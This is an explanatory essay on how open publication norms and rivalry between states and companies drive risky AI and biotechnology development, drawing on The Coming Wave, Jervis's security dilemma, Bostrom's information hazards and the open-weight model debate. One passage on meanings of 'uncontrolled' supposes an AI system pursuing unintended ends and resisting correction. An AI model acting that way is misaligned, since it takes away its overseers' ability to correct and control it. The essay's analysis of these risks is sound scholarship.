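# Open Research and Rivalry Between States as Drivers of Uncontrolled AI and Biotechnology

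## The claim and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do what people otherwise do by thinking. Synthetic biology is the branch of biotechnology in which people design new organisms or redesign existing ones. Both fields could yield new medicines and cleaner energy, but both could also help someone cause harm on a very large scale. Many people who worry about that harm think it is hard to prevent because researchers make their names by publishing fast and openly, and companies and governments fear falling behind a rival. In their view, these pressures, rather than anyone's decision, set the pace of the work and let it reach people nobody has vetted.

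*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is a widely read version of this explanation. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and later became head of Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. They name three drivers behind AI and synthetic biology: competition between states, very large financial rewards, and an open research culture, meaning the norms and rewards that lead researchers to publish findings, data, code and materials for anyone to use. Because these drivers affect so many people in so many places, they expect scores of governments, companies and smaller groups to continue whatever regulators do, taking risks that fall on everyone. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a later chapter adds the ego of scientists and engineers and the need for new tools against problems such as climate change and food shortages. That need is a good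 reason to continue the research, which is partly why the drivers are hard to argue against.

### Containment and the four features

Suleyman and Bhaskar use "containment" to mean the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially close down a technology. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave*, the publisher's 2025 reprint of a chapter, extends this to every stage of development and use, and in some circumstances to stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. This is a high standard, and a licensing scheme that slowed a technology but gave nobody the power to shut it down would not meet it.

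They doubt that anyone can meet the standard because, they argue, almost every basic technology since stone tools has become cheaper and easier to use and has then spread. Inventors have seldom controlled how their inventions were used. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and for helping the blind, and he was horrified that most buyers wanted music. This historical argument is weaker than it looks. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs remark that professional historians would find its picture of successive waves simplistic. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the book's glossary defines a wave as the global spread of a generation of technology, so a history of waves will contain few technologies that people held back.

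The rest of the case for pessimism concerns four features that, on this account, set AI and synthetic biology apart from earlier technologies.

AI and biotechnology are both general technologies. One of DeepMind's systems, Gato, could perform about 600 tasks, and techniques for engineering living cells also have many applications. Biologists and security officials have long used the term "dual-use" for research meant to do good whose results could also do serious harm. Suleyman and Bhaskar use a broader term, "omni-use", for technologies with uses everywhere. Such a technology becomes part of every industry, so restricting it also restricts many harmless and valuable things.

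AI and biotechnology both change quickly, which Bhaskar and Suleyman call hyper-evolution. In their summary of *The Coming Wave* for the Next Big Idea Club, they point out that within a few years AI models grew from hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to trillions, while the cost of reading DNA fell steeply. A rule drafted for one generation of a technology may take effect after a newer one has arrived.

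Their impact is asymmetric, in that a few people can do what once took an army or an industry. The book's military example is a band of Ukrainian volunteers who in 2022 fixed explosives to cheap drones and destroyed Russian vehicles and a supply base. Its biological example is weaker. At a university seminar shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, a professor Suleyman does not name argued that, with DNA synthesis getting cheaper, a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room objected that such diseases must be difficult to create and that controls must exist. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", his term for avoiding thoughts of dark possibilities. Explaining their reaction does not answer their objection, and how far published knowledge is from a working weapon is one of the main facts in dispute.

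The last feature is autonomy. AI systems increasingly act without a person approving each step, often for reasons their makers cannot trace. This describes AI much better than biology, although an organism that reproduces also continues without instructions. The imbalance between the two fields is present throughout *The Coming Wave*. In his review for Air University, Captain Brad Worley complains that the book lacks detailed discussion of synthetic biology, and he judges that it overstates the threat from both fields.

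### A scientist, a company and a state

The features belong to the technology. The drivers act on people, and they act differently on a scientist, a company and a government.

The pressure on scientists comes from the priority rule, the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes it first. *Intense Competition among Scientists Has Gotten out of Hand*, in Scientific American, traces the rule to the earliest days of science and says that credit is still how scientists are rewarded. Jeffrey Flier's *Credit and Priority in Scientific Discovery* says that most people enter science for other reasons but cannot have a successful career without credit, which they get mainly through journal articles. A biologist who finds something that others could misuse could wait six months and take advice before publishing. But if another laboratory is close behind, it will publish in the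 meantime and take the credit. The finding will then be public anyway, so her delay will have protected nobody.

The usual defence of the priority rule is that it spreads researchers sensibly over different lines of work and seems a fair way to reward them. Hannah Rubin and Mike Schneider report this defence in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, but they argue that the formal models behind it leave out important aspects of how credit is given.

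The priority rule is narrower than open research culture, though people often confuse the two. It rewards a researcher for publishing first, even if she keeps her data and materials to herself. Full openness draws on another norm, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton called "communism", meaning that findings belong to the whole community. According to *The reward system of science*, it is one of four norms he identified in science. In AI, the fullest form of sharing is the release of open weights, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people hold.

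A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability, has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and its investors fund it because they expect it to lead or at least keep up. If its managers delay a model for more safety tests and a competitor releases one, customers may leave and raising more money becomes harder. Even careful managers feel this pressure if they expect the competitor not to wait. SuperSummary quotes the book's description of profit as "perhaps the most persistent, entrenched, dispersed incentive of all", alongside a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Drug companies face the same pressure, but in most countries they cannot sell a medicine until a regulator has seen trial results, which limits how much they can rush.

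For states, the mechanism is the security dilemma. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined it as a situation in which many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. In his example, Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, the British saw it as directed against them and overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany. This can happen even when neither side wants war, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* uses it to explain how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and at war.

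Jervis analysed such situations with two simple games. In each, a player can cooperate (here, hold back) or defect (go ahead). The analysis depends on how the player ranks the four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for one state | Rank in the Stag Hunt | Rank in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1 | 2 |
| It goes ahead, the rival holds back | 2 | 1 |
| Both go ahead | 3 | 3 |
| It holds back, the rival goes ahead | 4 | 4 |

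In the Stag Hunt, both states like mutual restraint best, and only distrust keeps them from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by going ahead whatever the other does, so in a single round both go ahead, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint. Cooperation becomes reasonable if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely. Much of the disagreement about AI is over which game describes the United States and China. Someone who sees a Stag Hunt will work on reassurance, while someone who sees a Prisoner's Dilemma will want penalties and inspections.

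Jervis argued that the bottom row, the harm to a state that holds back while its rival does not, drives the dilemma most strongly. American officials disagreed about how great this harm would be when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant almost certain catastrophe. Jervis wrote in the article's abstract that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Dual-use research does badly on the second condition because, from outside, a laboratory studying a pathogen to make a vaccine can look much like one developing a weapon.

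Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that states also create races by assuming their rivals are already racing. They describe the defeat of the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie by DeepMind's program AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after which Beijing declared that it would lead the world in AI by 2030. A footnote in Jervis's article gives an older example, a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum listed the possibilities that Britain, Russia or both would build, but not that neither would, and it recommended building.

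### Two kinds of rivalry, and their quarrel with openness

"The race" in AI usually means both competition between companies and competition between states. A government can impose the same delay on every company in its country, which removes the fear that a careful company will lose to a careless one. States have no higher authority that could do this, and Jervis's argument starts from that absence. States also stand to lose more, since a company that falls behind may go bankrupt, whereas a state may fear for its independence. Evidence about one rivalry therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to the other. The two also reinforce each other, because a company that faces new rules at home can object that they will give a foreign power the lead.

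Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood make a related point in their 2025 review of *The Coming Wave* for the military journal Joint Force Quarterly. They read Suleyman as relying on the nation-state to contain these technologies, but argue that almost anyone could eventually use what American or Chinese researchers develop, so no state can expect to contain the technologies alone. They conclude that containment has to be international and that states will have to give up some sovereignty to achieve it.

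Lists of drivers also tend to obscure the conflict between open research and rivalry. The priority rule rewards scientists for disclosing their results, though competition for credit can make them secretive until they publish. Rivalry often encourages more lasting secrecy. A government that fears an enemy classifies its research, and a company with a lead keeps its methods private, as AI companies increasingly do. Fiercer rivalry might therefore reduce the spread of dangerous knowledge, but outsiders would also see less of what the leading laboratories were doing. If rivalry eased, more might become public, including things that some people would rather keep secret.

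### Three meanings of "uncontrolled"

Whether either outcome would count as an improvement depends on what "uncontrolled" means, and the debate uses the word in three senses.

"Uncontrolled" can mean that anyone can obtain the technology. Bhaskar and Suleyman use this sense when they write that the new tools "will be available to everyone, billionaires and street hustlers". On this meaning, the danger comes from the people who use the technology, and open research is the driver most directly to blame.

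"Uncontrolled" can mean that nobody can halt development. Suleyman and Bhaskar think moratoria (agreed temporary halts to a kind of research) are unlikely to work, because they doubt that states or companies would give up such valuable powers unilaterally. Rivalry is the main cause of this kind of uncontrolled development, which could occur even if only two governments had the technology.

"Uncontrolled" can also mean that people cannot control the system itself. An AI system might pursue ends its makers did not intend and resist correction, or an engineered organism might escape and spread. Neither openness nor rivalry is necessary for this. A single secret laboratory with no competitor could build something it failed to control, though haste would presumably make this more likely.

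The remedies therefore differ. Withholding a paper may keep a method from a terrorist, but it does nothing to slow a government that already has it. A treaty that halts the largest AI projects does not remove open-weight models that have already been released. Suleyman and Bhaskar's "containment" covers all three senses, so it is useful as a general term but a poor guide to what any particular measure would achieve.

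### Four views

People who accept some part of the claim draw four conclusions from it. Some would limit publication because they consider certain findings, methods and models too dangerous to give to everyone. Others would keep research open because secrecy also shuts out critics and the people who build defences. A third group thinks competitors should stop racing, since the race leaves all of them worse off and they could agree on restraint. A fourth group replies that somebody will build the technology anyway, so the more careful party should stay ahead.

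Publication policy and racing are separate questions, so one person can hold two of these views. A biologist may want a dangerous method withheld and also want her country to keep its lead in the field. An AI researcher may favour open weights for today's models and an international halt to much larger ones. Bhaskar and Suleyman seek a balance between openness and closure, and their programme includes both choke points to slow the technology and international treaties. Keeping research open is harder to reconcile with staying ahead, because a rival can read whatever a country publishes, but someone who thinks openness makes a country inventive can support both.

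## The case for limiting what is published

People who would limit publication usually accept open research in general but want exceptions for findings, methods and models that could help someone kill on a large scale. They argue that some true findings make mass harm easier. Nobody can take such a finding back once it is public. The researcher who publishes it gets the credit but shares the danger with everyone else. They conclude that the researcher's own judgement is a poor safeguard, even if she is careful and means well.

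### Findings that make harm cheaper

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be a hazard without any details, because a capable person may need only to learn that something is possible. A public warning about a harmful method creates an attention hazard, because it saves someone who wants to do harm from searching through the many possible methods.

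The attention hazard partly answers the objection that dangerous information is already on the internet. It also complicates censorship, because trying to suppress an idea draws attention to its value. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no secret leaked: American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme.

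Lewis and colleagues argue that in biotechnology, information is increasingly a greater security concern than physical materials. They would judge the danger of publishing a finding by how much it adds to what is already widely available. If an attacker needs several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to publish, and it may be a technique rather than a result. The danger also depends on who the likely attacker is. Publishing an easy finding gives little help to a sophisticated state programme, which could probably rediscover it, but much more to the many unskilled attackers who could not.

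Supporters of limits on publication accept that no clear line separates safe biology from dangerous biology. When the hazard is uncertain, they usually favour caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one. This argument is strongest when the benefits of publishing are modest. If secrecy could delay a vaccine or treatment, caution could also do great harm.

### Why code and protocols worry people more than papers

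A scientific paper usually leaves its reader with a lot of work to do. Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, are concerned about the computer code, datasets and "materials" (detailed instructions and videos rather than physical samples) that researchers now share alongside their papers. They think openness improves protection against disease in most biological research, but they worry about a small, dangerous subset.

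In that subset, shared code may let someone do at a computer what once took laboratory skill and equipment. Large datasets about viruses help vaccine designers but could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Detailed protocols record tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and rarely describe in papers. Lack of that skill keeps many people from misusing published biology. A good protocol can also tempt well-meaning people to attempt work without proper training or a suitable laboratory. Similarly, releasing an AI model's weights, rather than only a paper about it, spares others the work of training one.

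### Permanent release and private credit

Researchers who doubt whether to publish a finding have a reason to wait, because they can still publish it later but cannot take it back once it is out. The exception is when a rival is about to publish it anyway. *Dual dual-use research of concern* (Satyanarayana, 2011), an editorial in the Indian Journal of Medical Research, attributes a broader objection to a report from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, which is that basic findings will come out through another journal, a website or a repeat of the experiment. The harder a discovery is to make, the weaker this objection is.

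Employers and funders add to the pressure to publish that the priority rule creates. Lewis and colleagues point out that researchers seldom get tenure for work they choose not to publish, and that funders increasingly require them to make their data public. Journal editors could act as a check but have rarely done so. Satyanarayana reports that Nature and its sister journals received 74,000 biology papers between 2004 and 2008 and identified 28 as dual-use concerns. At the time he wrote, no journal had rejected a paper on biosecurity grounds. This could mean that very few papers were dangerous or that editors were poor at recognising danger. Critics he cites say that scientists have a conflict of interest in publishing and do not understand security, but he adds that security officials may not understand the science.

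Authors can now bypass journals by posting preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Smith and Sandbrink cite an analysis in which 68% of preprint servers screened submissions in some way. They also report that at least one paper refused by a server over public-health concerns later appeared on another.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody cared about credit, researchers would probably publish too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who want only what is best for everyone, and who each decide alone whether to take some action, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Only one of them has to publish for the discovery to become public, so the outcome depends on whoever has the most favourable view of publication. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often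 the bidder who has most overestimated what the object is worth.

In their model, a release has a true value V, which is negative if the release does more harm than good. Each group estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is below x. A group wrongly approves a harmful release when its error is larger than −V, which has probability p = 1 − F(−V). If n groups make independent errors, the probability that none of them makes this mistake is (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

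Suppose each group has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a release harmless. With five groups, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With 20 groups, it is 88%. The desire for credit makes a release more likely by raising each group's chance of error. If that chance were 20%, at least one of five groups would release 67% of the time.

The chance of release depends heavily on whether the groups' errors are independent. If every group relies on the same risk assessment, they are all right or all wrong together, and the chance stays at 10% however many groups there are. Real laboratories are probably somewhere in between, since they read the same literature but have different advisers. The error rate in the table is still 10%, and the middle column is for groups that all share one judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise.

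| Groups able to release | Independent judgements | Shared judgement half the time | Independent judgements, majority vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | below 0.001% |

The last column shows why Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group. Under their principle of conformity, someone in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. The group can pool its evidence and reasoning, although telling the others about a dangerous discovery may itself leak it. Each member can also ask what she would believe if she knew she was the most optimistic person in the group, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Or members can keep their own opinions but follow a law, a journal's procedure or a majority vote. If they cannot consult one another, they can try to predict how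 a vote would go.

Voting works much less well when judgements are correlated. If all the groups have made the same mistake, they will all vote for release. This might happen on a panel made up entirely of virologists.

The principle's proponents also admit that it would presumably have ruled out Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, because most colleagues with the same access would have voted against him. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a fairer vote might include outsiders. They also suggest that scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have usefully corrected for this. Scientists now win prizes for originality and for being first, so there is less excess caution to correct.

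Deferring to an institution also makes sense only if its oversight is adequate. If researchers follow only their national laws, the most permissive country sets the limits for all the others. According to an index that Smith and Sandbrink cite, only 1% of countries had appropriate oversight of dual-use research with especially dangerous pathogens. The rules are unsettled even in the United States. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, reports that an executive order superseded the planned 2024 federal policy, and that the replacement was still in development on 28 July 2026.

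### Openness and the pace of AI

The arguments so far concern misuse. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), adds that openness could make an AI race more dangerous even if nobody intends harm. He separately considers openness about source code, scientific ideas, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals, because he expects their effects to differ. He thinks more openness is mostly good in the short term, since it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost, but he worries about the final stages of a race to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people.

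If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them will then be close to the front, and the leader's margin will be small. Bostrom supposes that a method for controlling the system takes six months to design and test, and that this work cannot begin until the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could stop to do this work and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. Developers would face the same choice if a safety measure made the system much slower. The more competitors there are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

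This argument applies only to some kinds of openness. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is probably beneficial, because it lets outsiders contribute to the safety work and supervise the project's plans. He thinks openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make a race closer, but that wider access would also make it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI.

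How much published methods help developers catch up depends on what those developers lack. If few of them can afford enough computing power, free algorithms will help few newcomers reach the front. Secrecy also preserves only the leader's opportunity to pause, and the leader may use its lead to get further ahead instead.

When Bostrom wrote, large AI companies regularly published their research, partly because talented young researchers wanted employers who would let them build a reputation. Large AI companies are now more secretive, so his concern applies most directly to the companies that still publish methods and weights.

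### Remedies short of secrecy

Most people who hold this view want something between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Lewis and colleagues suggest releasing information in whatever way most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

An author can delay release to give others time to assess the risk or prepare a defence before the full finding appears. The delay is useful only if somebody uses that time, and the author may lose credit for being first.

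Redaction means publishing a finding without the details needed to misuse it. This reduces a data hazard, but readers still learn that the result is achievable, and the work is harder to check. Smith and Sandbrink suggest publishing simulated data or a less risky part of the real data instead of the full set.

Under managed access, vetted people can use a dataset, method or model that the public cannot obtain. In medical research, the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which holds British patient records, already screens applicants and reviews their plans before letting them use the data. Under a stricter version, researchers submit code to be run on data they cannot see. An AI developer can keep a model on its own servers and let people use it through an application programming interface (API), through which software sends requests and receives answers. The developer can then refuse some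 uses and cut off customers. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 this way, limiting access at first while it assessed the risks.

An AI developer can also leave dangerous data out of training, such as documents on how to make pathogens more harmful. This gives some protection even if the developer later releases the model's weights. But a user who has the missing documents can train the model further on them or include them in a request, and the model may also infer some of their content from ordinary biology.

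Companies largely choose among these measures themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, finds that safety practices differ widely between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. Without such a standard, the most permissive developer can still release capabilities that others withhold. The study proposes tiers of release, with more openness for models that developers have shown to be safe.

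Lewis and colleagues, like Smith and Sandbrink, would prefer to assess risks before research begins, because a public quarrel over a finished paper draws attention to its most dangerous part. One opportunity is preregistration, when scientists file a research plan before starting work. Assessment at that stage would miss some cases, because dangerous findings often come from exploratory work whose results nobody could have specified in advance.

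### Gatekeepers

All these measures give somebody the power to decide what is dangerous and who can be trusted with it. Bostrom concedes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that for many insiders "access to classified information is the chief source of their power". Smith and Sandbrink warn that judging applicants by their institution's track record may conflict with fair access to findings. A researcher might also invent a security concern to avoid showing poor or fabricated data.

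Honest gatekeepers also make mistakes. When researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a supposedly new botulinum toxin, they made it harder for others to check how dangerous it was. The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one reviewer can block a paper. If each of five reviewers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a valuable paper dangerous, they will block 41% of valuable papers. A majority vote would avoid most of these errors, just as it avoids most reckless releases.

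Supporters of limits can answer part of the objection by improving how decisions to withhold research are made. Peer reviewers can see the full data, which makes it harder to hide bad work by claiming that it is dangerous to publish. Bostrom suggests that outsiders should take part if society decides to steer research, because scholars are likely to favour their own fields. But outsiders must see secret findings to judge them, and each additional reader could leak them. The case for accepting these drawbacks is strongest for the few findings that could contribute to a catastrophe. For lesser dangers, even Lewis and colleagues sometimes favour disclosure, as they do in the botulinum case.

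Another drawback would remain even with better panels. Bostrom suggests that the strongest reason to refuse all exceptions may be that norms of truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile, and that scholars who allow themselves convenient exceptions could weaken those norms everywhere.

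## The case for open research

Defenders of open research think science is reliable because researchers can check one another's work, and that secrecy protects mistakes. They often appeal to the four norms that Merton described in 1942. The first is communism, the sharing of findings. Under universalism, scientists should judge a claim by the evidence, whatever the claimant's nationality or standing. Under organised scepticism, they should test a claim before accepting it. Under disinterestedness, they should put knowledge ahead of personal gain. Merton thought scientists seldom cheated because other experts would examine their results, not because they were unusually honest. All of this depends on shared findings, since nobody else can test a result that its discoverer keeps secret.

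### What others do with open findings

The Human Genome Project turned this ideal into a rule. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016) describes how the project's publicly funded laboratories agreed to post every stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 base pairs online within 24 hours of reading it. Funders later extended the practice to other kinds of biological data. They expected it to make experiments easier to repeat, and to let other scientists combine datasets and find things the original team had not looked for.

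Openness also saves time in an outbreak. In January 2020, Chinese scientists posted the genome of the new coronavirus online, and within days Moderna and American government scientists had designed a vaccine.

Biologists who share everything can still run into security rules. Bezuidenhout and Morrison found that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, asked researchers to share data with as few restrictions as possible and to confirm that they had considered misuse. Dual-use policy has concentrated on journal articles, while open-data policy covers raw data in public databases, so a journal's security review may come after the data are public. Some life scientists now make exceptions in otherwise open releases. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, published the weights, code and training data of its DNA model Evo 2, but it had excluded viruses that infect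 people, animals and plants from the training data.

In AI, the argument for outside scrutiny is mainly an argument for open weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that researchers need the weights for much of their work on safety and on how models work internally. Companies that keep models on their own servers also retire them regularly, so other people cannot repeat earlier experiments. But weights alone do not reveal the training data, and without it an outsider may be unable to tell whether a model solved a test or had already seen the answers.

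Defenders of computer systems can also run open models on their own machines to look for security flaws, without sending sensitive data to another company or needing its permission. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to study an open model to find weaknesses in closed models like it.

### Openness and concentrated power

Someone who doubts that openness improves security may still support it because the alternative leaves a few companies or governments in charge. The developer of a closed model alone decides what the model will do. Kapoor and colleagues consider this a serious power because people increasingly get information and communicate through such models. With open weights, others can set different limits. They can also adapt models in different ways, which reduces the risk that one flaw will affect everybody. That benefit is uncertain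 because a popular open model passes its flaws to every product built on it, and its developer cannot make anyone install a fix.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, makes the political argument more strongly. It warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of firms. It criticises OpenAI and Meta for moving towards opening only models behind the frontier and keeping their most advanced ones closed. The essay proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. This rule leaves room for independent testing before release.

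Companies that release open weights make similar arguments, though they also have commercial reasons. *Beyond the Binary* names Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek among those pursuing open release in 2025, and notes that giving a model away can increase demand for a company's other products or serve a national strategy. The Chinese developer Z.AI set out its position with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that open weights spread the ability to develop, govern and benefit from AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. For example, communities can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect.

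Yet Tse and colleagues would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. Z.AI used managed access before making its GLM-5.3 model open. Vetted security partners tested it first, more users then gained access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The practical differences between Z.AI and supporters of limits are therefore smaller than the differences between their slogans.

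Releasing a model's weights is more likely to spread the use of that model than the ability to build the next one. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and people who download the largest ones still need expensive hardware to run them. Open release also does little to reduce a few companies' control of the chip market. The AI Frontiers essay concedes that only a few rich firms may be able to train frontier models, and that these firms may stop giving their models away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the effect of open weights on competition as an unresolved question.

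### What a release adds

Defenders of openness usually accept that open models can help someone do harm. They ask how much a release adds to the harm people could already do with closed models, web searches and other existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues call this increase marginal risk. If an open model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen that anyone could find online, the release has added little risk.

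Their framework has six steps. The right-hand column of the table shows how they applied it in February 2024 to the use of AI to find software flaws.

| Step | What the analyst asks | AI that finds software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | What harm can they do without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw |
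| Existing defences | What already protects people? | Defenders search for flaws too, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report problems |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way; providers of closed models also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defence | How could defences adapt? | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
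| Uncertainty | What does the conclusion assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not favour attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk from the models of early 2024 was low. That conclusion holds only if every assumption in the last row is true. Z.AI had security partners test GLM-5.3 before it released the weights, which suggests that even a committed open-weight developer no longer takes those assumptions for granted.

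The same steps can count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open image models that people use to make sexual images of others without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but users can tune an open model to depict a particular person. Someone with no expertise can then run it on a laptop. The developer of a closed model can at least try to block such requests. The general models were already too widespread to withdraw, so Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the specialised versions and the distribution of the images.

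When they examined seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They concluded that those studies had not shown an increase in risk, not that the risks were small. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over what to do while such evidence is missing. The AI Frontiers essay would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. *Beyond the Binary* replies that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear harm could be a serious mistake when nobody can recall the model. The framework cannot settle this, because it has no way to weigh benefits against risks and does not cover dangers nobody has yet imagined.

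### When disclosure helps defenders more

The fifth step, ease of defence, matters most to people who argue that openness makes everyone safer. They often take their examples from computer security, where researchers commonly warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics also drew on computer security to argue for faster publication, saying that determined attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

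Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when that reasoning holds. Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the knowledge themselves or who cannot use it. It most helps those in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea may help an expert, while code and model weights help people with less skill or money.

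Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it or if it brings more people to work on the problem. They must also be able to build a defence and get it to everyone who needs it at reasonable cost.

Nearly all these factors favour publishing software flaws. Attackers have a good chance of finding a flaw on their own, so publication helps them less. Programmers can often remove the flaw completely with a patch written within weeks, which automatic updates then deliver. Weaknesses in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. The case for publishing how to enrich uranium is weaker still, because that knowledge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours shelter from it.

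In biology, how much publication helps defenders varies more. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and publishing a way to make a virus equally hard to vaccinate against would help defenders little. The case for publication is better if a treatment can follow within a reasonable time. The coronavirus genome is a favourable example for openness because the virus was already spreading, so publishing the genome helped vaccine designers a great deal and potential attackers very little. The same would not be true of instructions for making a new pathogen.

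Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that AI resembles software security, because much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which no software update can fix. Software that detects fakes may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking telephone calls might require surveillance. Large technology companies also employ enough researchers to discover many defensive ideas themselves, so they may need publication less than poorer attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

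They left out the benefits of openness unrelated to security, such as economic growth and public oversight of laboratories, which could still justify publication. Their argument about social habits also applies less to AI that finds software flaws, because software makers can patch those flaws. Much then depends on whether people install the patch before attackers use the flaw.

### Many small releases

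Shevlane and Dafoe disagree with a common use of marginal risk, the argument that publishing adds little risk because somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every researcher can use the others as an excuse.

OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows the difficulty of judging a new model's risk by comparing it with existing models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's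 *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes this comparison as a moving target. The best models on the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so each new model could add very little to existing capabilities even as models in general came close to expert level.

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and each of 20 successive open models adds 0.2 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully report a small increase over the previous model, but after 20 releases the yearly chance is 5%. The twentieth developer would report an increase of four percentage points if it compared the current risk with the risk without AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about which comparison they use. Some policies also let a company weaken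 its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that one careless company could then lead many others to lower their standards.

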